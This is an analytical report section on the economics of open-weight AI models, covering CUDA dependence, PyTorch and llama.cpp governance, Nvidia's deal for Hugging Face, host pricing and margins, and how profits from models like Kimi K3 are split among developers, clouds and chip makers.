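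AI agents are reducing the labour needed to move inference software to chips other than Nvidia's. Anthropic's head of compute, Tom Brown, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware, and Anthropic has announced that it will install two gigawatts of AMD's chips. Getting software to run takes much less work than tuning it for millions of customers, but Shan and colleagues, who use agents for similar work, think the difficulty of writing and testing software protects Nvidia less than it did a year ago. The reduction in labour doesn't favour open models in particular. Anthropic can keep its port private, whereas hosts of open models benefit when AMD contributes its improvements to vLLM and SGLang.

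Nvidia has become a little more cooperative too. In 2025 it said it wouldn't help AMD adapt to changes in its library for communication between chips. In June 2026 it accepted AMD's code into a different library, which moves a model's working memory between machines.

Google's TPU chips long required PyTorch users to go through a translation layer that had to recompile a model whenever the size of its input changed. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, April 2026) presented Google's software for running PyTorch directly on TPUs. It was still in private testing in early September, with an open release expected in mid-October, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*. Some inference programs already support TPUs. Google's engineers wrote on vLLM's blog that it can run PyTorch models on them without changes to the models' code, and SGLang supports Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi on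 them. But Google mostly rents TPUs out through its own cloud, so a host that leaves CUDA this way becomes dependent on Google.

CANN is Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA. American export controls give Chinese companies a strong reason to learn CANN even where CUDA is better, because they can't count on getting Nvidia's chips. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open CANN's source code, which should make it easier for outsiders to find faults and add kernels. Other chip makers would still have to rewrite much of CANN to use it, so it mainly gives Chinese developers a second supplier.

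CUDA is therefore no longer a chokepoint for someone running a small model on a Mac, and it is a weak one for a host that needs only a few machines. It is still a strong chokepoint for companies that train models or serve them across many machines, unless they can afford their own specialists. Several of the frontier firms that open weights are supposed to challenge can afford them.

### PyTorch after Meta

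Meta's researchers created PyTorch, and most AI developers now use it to build and train models. In September 2022 Meta transferred the project to a new PyTorch Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. AMD, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia joined Meta on the new foundation's first board. The board manages its money and trademark, while a separate group of maintainers makes the technical decisions. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, though companies pay many of them.

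The transfer dispersed ownership more than the work. In April 2026, conference slides for *TorchTPU* (van Greunen, Basile and Ko, 2026) still listed a Meta address for Jana van Greunen, the director of PyTorch engineering. Lee and colleagues cite research by Osborne and co-authors, who found that companies often contribute to shared frameworks to help their own products, without the right to govern those frameworks becoming more widely shared.

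A seat on the PyTorch Foundation's board does little to guarantee that PyTorch will work reliably on a company's chips. AMD had been a member from the start, but PyTorch's automatic tests still didn't run on any of its MI300X chips in December 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. AMD added MI300X chips to the tests over the following months. A chip maker gets reliable support mainly by supplying machines and engineers, which a small company may not be able to afford.

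Still, Meta would gain little by trying to close PyTorch or make it worse on other companies' hardware. Anyone can copy the code under its permissive licence, and the other board members have the staff to keep developing it. Meta also buys chips from both Nvidia and AMD, so it benefits when the same program runs well on both. PyTorch looks more like Linux than Android. It is a default that would be very expensive to replace, but no owner can take away the version people already have.

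### Who writes llama.cpp

Widder, who had argued with Whittaker and West that openness doesn't redistribute power in AI, also helped conduct the most detailed study of the software for running models at home. In March 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp to run Meta's first LLaMA models on an ordinary computer. Meta's own code was written for a powerful Nvidia card, the kind that then cost at least $1,599. Gerganov originally described his program as "hacked in an evening" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

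Gerganov's main trick in llama.cpp was to quantise the weights, which means storing each one in fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but only 3.5 at 4 bits, which fits in a laptop's memory. The smaller version also runs faster, because the computer has to read all the weights for each token. A computer that reads 50 gigabytes a second can produce at most about 14 tokens a second with the 4-bit version and 3.6 with the 16-bit version. Popular programs such as Ollama and LM Studio build on llama.cpp.

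Lee and colleagues collected all 7,681 code contributions that llama.cpp accepted from March 2023 to March 2026. They sorted the contributions by the files changed and traced contributors' employers through email addresses and profiles. Individuals' share of contributions fell from about 65% in the first quarters to about 30% by 2026, as companies and the project's core team did more. Over the same period, llama.cpp expanded from supporting only ordinary processors to 17 kinds of hardware.

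| Chip maker | Its software | Contributions accepted | Share of downloads of hardware-specific versions, in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | CUDA | about 800 | 24.3 |
| Apple | Metal | about 420 | 8.7 |
| Intel | SYCL | about 280 | 4.5 |
| Huawei | CANN | about 130 | 6.3 |
| AMD | ROCm | fewer | 5.5 |
| Qualcomm | Hexagon, Adreno | fewer | 0.5 |

Nvidia leads, but by much less than in data centres. The download shares are only a rough guide, because they exclude the many people who get llama.cpp as part of another program.

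Model developers did little of the work of adding support for their models to llama.cpp. By March 2026 it supported 104 model families, the largest number of them designed by Chinese companies. Among the 69 families with at least five accepted contributions, the typical developer had made none of the contributions to its own family. The core llama.cpp team made 34.4% of contributions to model support, and people whose employer Lee and colleagues couldn't identify made another 30.2%.

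In February 2026 Gerganov and his team joined Hugging Face as employees. Early investors had given their company enough money to start, but not a lasting way to pay for maintenance. The code kept its permissive MIT licence. Hugging Face's engineers had already helped write the script that converts models from the hub into GGUF and a feature that lets llama.cpp download models directly from the hub.

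### Did control move to chip makers and the hub?

Lee and colleagues conclude that running models locally gives more people access but moves control to hardware vendors, the hub and the core maintainers. Their evidence about chip makers is mixed. Nvidia's engineers wrote only a small part of the CUDA code. The largest contributor was a researcher from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, acting in a personal capacity, and AMD and Moore Threads used the same code to get their own chips working.

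The better evidence concerns Vulkan, an open standard for programming graphics chips from different makers. Nvidia contributed almost nothing to llama.cpp's Vulkan code until late 2024, but made about half of the contributions to it by 2026. One contribution added support for a feature found only on Nvidia's chips, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makers' chips could follow. Nvidia is clearly using an open project to make its own products faster, but an optional feature for its chips doesn't slow down anyone else's. The argument that Nvidia has captured llama.cpp would be stronger if the maintainers had rejected or neglected code for rival chips, and Lee and colleagues report no instance of this.

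The decline in individuals' share doesn't show that they lost influence, either. If they wrote 65 of 100 contributions in an early quarter and 300 of 1,000 in a later one, their share would fall by more than half while their contributions more than quadrupled. Counting contributions also gives a one-line correction the same weight as months of work.

Anyone can copy llama.cpp's code, which limits Hugging Face's power over it. Iwan Kawrakow, who wrote many of llama.cpp's methods for compressing weights, already maintains a separate version called ik_llama.cpp. Another group could do the same if Hugging Face neglected the original, much as Oracle, SUSE and CIQ did after Red Hat restricted its source code. Supporting a new model family typically takes about five contributions. Chinese companies added 16 designs in the six months to March 2026, so keeping up with them would take roughly 80 contributions,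 or three a week. A small paid team could realistically do that, though one volunteer probably couldn't. The team would also have to maintain the code for 17 kinds of hardware.

Before llama.cpp, someone who wanted to run LLaMA at home more or less needed an Nvidia card. Now they can choose among many makers' chips, including several rarely used in data centres. Hugging Face has gained influence over which models are easy to run, but users depend less on any single chip maker than they did in early 2023.

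Lee and colleagues make a stronger case about maintenance, since somebody has to pay for it. They propose extending an American public funding programme for open-source software to inference programs, which would make it easier for a project to stay independent. They also want the Federal Trade Commission to investigate dependence on particular formats and to require developers of large open models to supply tested code for at least one kind of hardware other than Nvidia's. This requirement would help users of other chips, but it would make releasing weights more expensive for developers, who could keep them private instead.

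### What changes if Nvidia owns the hub

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion in September 2026, seven months after the llama.cpp team joined the company. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use Hugging Face's hub. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that the hub would stay open to every model developer, cloud provider and chip maker, and that nobody would need Nvidia's hardware to use it.

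Hugging Face reportedly turned down an earlier offer of $500 million from Nvidia so that no single investor could dominate it. Its investors included Nvidia, Google, Amazon, Intel, AMD and Qualcomm. HotHardware's *It's Official* notes that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI". Huang said Delangue approached Nvidia about the sale.

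For popular models, Hugging Face is only the default source, because companies can download the files from other sites or keep their own copies. Kimi K3's 1.5-terabyte file takes about 20 minutes to download over a connection of ten gigabits a second. Developers can also publish on several hubs at once, whereas phone users can't easily use several operating systems. Hugging Face is harder to replace for less popular models, because it may hold the only public copy of a specialised derivative or dataset. Its search results, model cards and download counts also help people decide what to use, and a new site would need years to build a comparable record.

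Since Nvidia gains when people run open models, it is less likely to close the hub than to steer developers towards its own products. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) identifies this steering as what to watch. Nvidia could make its own hardware the suggested option on a model's page, or have the llama.cpp team prepare new models for its chips first. If a new open model is most valuable in its first 90 days, a two-week delay on other chips would make their makers miss about 15% of that period, and this could happen with every release.

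The US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and whether Nvidia could use the hub against rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. It is also discussing buying Reflection AI or investing more in it, so it could soon own a developer of open models, the main hub and the employer of llama.cpp's core team, in addition to CUDA and the most widely used chips.

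Nvidia's larger rivals could respond to steering. AMD already writes much of its own support for vLLM and SGLang, which Hugging Face doesn't control, and it could pay people to do the same for llama.cpp. Google and Amazon could promote a hub of their own. A small chip maker has fewer engineers and no cloud customers to bring to a new hub, so it depends much more on Nvidia keeping its promises.

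## Who earns the money when models are free?

Kimi K3 is free to download, but a company that uses it through a host pays for every token. That money passes through several companies, most of which had no part in training the model.

### Where a payment goes

Hosts charge either by the token or for keeping a chip ready, and they often do not own the chips, as Sean (2026) explains in *Who Sells AI Inference, Explained*. Fireworks AI, one of the largest specialised hosts, rents capacity from several cloud providers, according to Sacra's *Fireworks' Software-First Inference Model*. Fireworks adds software that gets more tokens out of each chip.

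Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, estimates Fireworks' gross margin at about 50%. If a customer pays $100, about $50 covers computing, and most of that presumably goes to the clouds. Suppose a cloud spends $30 of the $50 on Nvidia's chips, and the rest covers buildings, power, interest and profit. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so it would keep about $22 of the $30 after production costs. The model's developer gets nothing unless its licence entitles it to a share.

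The $30 is an assumption, and the payments don't happen in that order. The cloud company buys the chips first. The host often commits to renting them before it knows how many customers it will have, and it still owes the rent if customers don't come.

### Ninety hosts and the same file

Demirer and colleagues found 27 hosts on OpenRouter at the start of their count and 90 by December 2025. They date the first figure to early 2025 in their introduction but to November 2024 in their detailed count. The figure of 90 includes every host they had observed, so some may have left. Most of the newcomers sold open models.

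These hosts' main cost is the machine, so the cost of output depends on the rent and on how fast the machine works:

*cost per million tokens = hourly rent ÷ millions of tokens produced per hour*

The eight-chip machine that can run Kimi K3 would cost $40 an hour to rent, assuming $5 an hour per chip. At launch, K3 produced about 33 tokens a second for one user. If the machine serves 60 users at once at that speed, it produces roughly 2,000 tokens a second, or 7.2 million an hour.

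| Situation | Rent per hour | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 users at once | $40 | 2,000 | $5.56 |
| Half as many users | $40 | 1,000 | $11.11 |
| Software that doubles the speed | $40 | 4,000 | $2.78 |
| Rent rises by 30% | $52 | 2,000 | $7.22 |
| One user | $40 | 33 | $337 |

These are illustrations, not K3's real costs, and they leave out processing a customer's input, which hosts charge for separately. But they show why a host needs many customers. The WiNGPT Team's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) similarly found that the cost of additional output falls as a system does more work, though the savings shrink with scale.

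Suppose ten hosts of an open model can each produce a million tokens for $5.56 and all charge $8. One can win customers by charging $7.50, another can respond with $7, and they have reason to keep cutting until the price nears $5.56. A host with idle machines might charge less than that for a while, because it owes the rent anyway. The developer of a closed model can prevent this by deciding who may sell it and on what terms.

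Prices on OpenRouter partly fit this account. Weighted by use, the prices of open models changed in 10.5% of weeks, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Clouds that resold a closed model charged almost exactly what its developer did. Nagle and Yue attribute the low prices of open models to competition among hosts.

But hosts selling the same open model often charged very different prices, and their service differed too. Faster hosts tended to charge more. In 14% of observations, a host was more than five times as fast as the slowest one selling the same model. Some hosts also offer shorter context limits or store the weights less precisely.

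Demirer and colleagues' price elasticity of −1.11 also suggests that customers don't quickly switch to the cheapest host. If customers never responded to price more strongly than that, a host would earn the most by charging about ten times its running cost. Fireworks' estimated margin implies a price only about twice its computing cost, so customers probably respond much more over several months than from one day to the next.

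Competition among hosts is also limited to popular models. In late 2025, 14 open models had at least ten hosts each, while 137 had only one. A sole host can charge more than its running cost, but not too much more, because any other host can download the same model and offer it.

### What the specialised hosts keep

Sacra estimates that Fireworks' annualised revenue rose from about $305 million at the end of 2025 to $800 million in May 2026. At a 50% gross margin, that leaves $400 million a year for salaries, research, marketing and any profit. Nvidia made $77.5 billion in operating profit in its latest quarter, which is $400 million about every eleven hours.

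Fireworks' margin is lower than the 70% or more typical of subscription software, and it could shrink. One customer told Sacra that connecting to another host might take only a few hours, according to *Inference Commoditization Threatens Fireworks Margins*. Hosts try to avoid competing on price alone. According to Sacra's *Competitive Edge in Open Model Hosting*, Together AI seeks large volumes at low margins, while Baseten seeks companies in regulated industries that need more control over how they run models.

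Investors have become more optimistic about inference providers. Mandaro and Palazzolo write in *Boom Times for Inference Providers?* that less than a year earlier, their colleagues at The Information kept hearing doubts about these companies. Together AI raised $800 million in July (Deutscher, 2026, *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*). The funding may pay for growth, but it doesn't show that the company is profitable.

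A shortage of chips helps some hosts and hurts others. When chip rents rise by 30%, a host that signed a long contract at the old price can charge more while its costs stay the same. A host that rents by the month has to pass the increase on or earn less. Customers pay more to use the same free model, and much of the increase goes to whoever owns the chips.

Smaller clouds don't necessarily keep that money, because many of them borrowed to buy the chips. Patience reports that yields on some of CoreWeave's bonds rose above 15% in October, and that its shares fell 15.5% in a day as investors expected higher interest rates. Patience doesn't think the company is in trouble, since most of its future business is under contract with very large technology companies. But a cloud that has to borrow at 15% pays much of its income to lenders.

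### Can the large clouds charge more?

A company that already uses Azure has a contract with Microsoft, and its security staff have approved the service. Suppose a specialised host charges $1 less per million tokens than Azure, but checking and approving it costs $50,000. A company that uses 10 billion tokens a month saves $10,000 a month and recovers the cost in five months. A company that uses a tenth as much needs more than four years, so it will probably stay with Azure.

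Existing contracts can have the same effect. If a company has committed to spending $10 million a year with a cloud provider but would otherwise spend only $9 million, the next $1 million of tokens it buys there costs it nothing extra, while buying them from a cheaper host would add to its total bill.

The large clouds have begun using this advantage to sell Kimi K3:

- Microsoft offered K3 to Azure customers through Fireworks in July, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Foundry is Microsoft's platform for choosing and running models.
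- Amazon added K3 to Bedrock, its equivalent service, in September under a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot, as 吕 (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*. Alibaba Cloud also sells K3 on similar terms.
- Google was discussing an agreement with Moonshot in August, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026), which relays Reuters.

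Microsoft's arrangement suggests that a specialist can reach a large cloud's customers without winning them away from it. Microsoft presumably takes a share for providing access.

A large cloud can also compete with the hosts that rent its chips. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) points out that sellers of inference can give some customers faster service or a better place in the queue, and that outsiders can hardly detect this. A cloud could use this power against a specialised host, though that doesn't show that any cloud has.

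Some cloud providers also design their own chips, which lets them avoid paying Nvidia's margin. Microsoft's next inference chip, Maia 300, is due in 2027, and the company expects it to produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than leading systems. If competition keeps token prices the same, a provider with cheaper chips keeps the savings as profit.

But large clouds sometimes compete fiercely on price. According to BestHub, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu's cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine sold coding subscriptions for open models at lower prices than the models' developers did. Amazon and Microsoft don't publish separate figures for open models, so outsiders can't calculate their margins on them. The two companies probably escape some of the price pressure, especially with small customers, but it's unclear how much.

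### The developer asks for a share

Moonshot's terms have become stricter. Willison (2026) notes that its K2 licence required only that very large products display the model's name, and larger hosts needed no separate agreement. The technology blog Interconnected calls the $20 million revenue threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud that resells models exceeds it.

Moonshot asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3. Smaller clouds had already accepted similar agreements, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*. But in August the large ones were still discussing which revenue to count and how to audit token counts. Amazon may have agreed to less than 30%.

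At a 30% revenue share, a host with a running cost of $5.56 has to charge $7.94 to break even, because it keeps 70 cents of each dollar. If hosts sold $1 billion of K3 output a year, Moonshot would receive $300 million, as much as its annual recurring revenue in June. Moonshot wouldn't have to rent any chips to serve those customers, which matters because it had to turn subscribers away.

Hosts of K3 don't seem to compete much on price. Wallstreetcn found that Together and Modal charged about the same as Moonshot, while some other hosts, such as DigitalOcean, charged slightly less. The similarity is surprising because their costs must differ, but Wallstreetcn found no evidence that Moonshot had told them what to charge. The revenue share may discourage deep discounts, and hosts have little reason to undercut one another while customers want more K3 output than hosts can supply.

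Other developers are moving in the same direction. TMTPost's *免费的代价* describes the licences of Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax as a way to charge money. Competition from other open models limits these fees, so developers can probably charge them only while their models stay near the frontier.

### How investors reacted to two Chinese models

Share prices give a rough idea of who investors think will lose when a strong open model appears. Taboga compared how share prices reacted to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026.

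| Price change, in % | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| SOX semiconductor index | −9.1 | −5.8 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | no data | −35.1 |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1 |
| OpenAI futures | no data | −5.0 |
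| Anthropic futures | no data | −1.8 |

R1 was cheap to use, and DeepSeek reported very low training costs. Investors seem to have concluded that AI would need fewer chips, so Nvidia's shares fell the most. K3 cost nearly as much as leading closed models, so it didn't give investors the same reason to expect lower demand for chips. Taboga interprets K3 as one more credible supplier at an existing price. That was worst for Z.ai, which until then had the highest-scoring open-weight model, and for MiniMax. Alibaba also releases open models, but it has a cloud business and many others, and its shares barely moved.

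Each figure compares the closing prices on the first and last days of the period. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but the market reacted only after people had seen early usage data and independent analyses. It reacted to K3 almost immediately. The first period covers a single trading day, from Friday to Monday, and the second covers two, so the figures aren't perfectly comparable.

Taboga doesn't claim that the models caused these changes. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July investors were also reassessing semiconductor shares while the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. The models' effects could even have been larger than the falls. If other news would have raised a share by 2% and it fell 5%, the model might have accounted for a fall of 7%.

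The OpenAI and Anthropic figures are especially uncertain. Neither company had public shares, so the figures come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few trades may move the price. Compared with the Nasdaq 100, OpenAI's futures did about two percentage points worse and Anthropic's did slightly better, which is weak evidence about closed developers. Z.ai's fall was so much larger than the market's that K3 very likely contributed to it.

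### Did open models sell more chips?

The January 2025 fear about chips has so far proved wrong. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. In the October 2026 quarter it reached $115.8 billion, about twice the $57.0 billion of a year earlier.

Taboga explains the growth partly by the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases demand so much that total consumption rises. Suppose a better model needs half as many chips per token and the price of a token falls by half. Chip use then rises only if people buy more than twice as many tokens. With an elasticity of −1.11, they would buy 2.16 times as many and chip use would rise by 8%, but with −0.8, they would buy 1.74 times as many and chip use would fall by 13%.

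But the −1.11 comes from customers moving between hosts, and the whole market probably responds less to price. New uses such as coding agents more plausibly explain most of the growth, because people would want many more tokens for them even at a constant price. Cheap open models may have made some of those uses affordable sooner.

A rough calculation suggests that specialised hosts account for only a small part of Nvidia's growth. If ten hosts had each grown as fast as Fireworks did between the end of 2025 and May 2026, and spent half their revenue on computing, their combined annual computing bill would have risen by about $2.5 billion. Even if clouds had spent three years' worth of that extra rent on Nvidia chips, they would have bought $7.5 billion of them, or roughly 5% of Nvidia's revenue over those five months. The calculation leaves out open models that companies run themselves or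 buy through the large clouds, so open models' true share could be considerably higher.

Nvidia doesn't report separate sales figures for open and closed models. In the October quarter it sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers and $47.5 billion to other clouds, industry and enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. The second group's purchases nearly tripled in a year, accounting for more than half of the total increase. Many companies that host open models rent from clouds in this group, but OpenAI does too.

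Closed developers' spending is easier to see. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, though much of its capacity comes from Google and Amazon, which design their own chips. The evidence fits the view that open models added to demand for chips, but Nvidia would probably have grown very fast without those models.

### What customers keep

When a customer uses an open model, most of the payment may well go to cloud providers and chipmakers. But the payment is often much smaller than what a closed vendor would have received, and closed vendors need chips too. The claim that profits have moved to cloud providers and chipmakers is therefore only partly right.

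Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill was about 60% of its revenue. The table shows where $100 that a customer used to spend on Anthropic's models would go after a switch to an open model. The figures for a cheap open model use Lindy's saving of about 90%. Those for K3 use a saving of 57%, which is how much less it cost to run Artificial Analysis's tests on K3 than on Claude Fable 5. The table assumes that half of what a host charges covers computing and that Moonshot gets its full 30%.

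| Who gets the $100 | Customer stays with Anthropic | Moves to a cheap open model | Moves to Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, as a saving | 0 | 90 | 57 |
| Model's developer, after computing | 40 | 0 | 13 |
| Host, after computing | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Suppliers of computing | 60 | 5 | 21 |

For the same work, the suppliers of computing get $5 from the cheap open model instead of $60, so the work would have to grow twelvefold for them to earn as much as before. In practice they lose less, because part of Anthropic's computing bill is for research that continues when one customer leaves, and because other customers will rent any spare capacity while chips are scarce. Open models therefore don't automatically enrich Nvidia. It earns so much because almost everyone working with open or closed models needs more chips than they can get.

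The customers keep most of the money in both examples, but these customers could switch. Nagle and Yue estimate that open-model users across the whole market actually saved at most $1.23 billion in 2025. The figure is surely higher now that open models handle so much more work, though nobody seems to have repeated the calculation.

Customers who stay with closed vendors gain if competition lowers those vendors' prices. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of token prices since 2020, finds a statistical break in May 2024, after which prices fell faster. It attributes the faster fall more to competition than to technology, and links the change to a price war that DeepSeek started and to the launch of GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini is a closed model, so the change can't be attributed to open models alone.

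Nagle and Yue also cite an estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) that chatbots such as ChatGPT give consumers benefits worth $97 billion beyond what they pay. That is large even compared with Nvidia's profits. But the estimate covers all chatbots, and the best known run on closed models, so it should not be counted as a gain from open weights.

Many of the customers who save money are companies that sell applications. Nagle and Yue expect much of the value in AI to go to this part of the industry. If Lindy's competitors can also switch to DeepSeek, they can cut their prices, and Lindy will have to pass much of its 90% saving on to its users. An office-software company whose customers can't easily leave could switch too and keep the saving.
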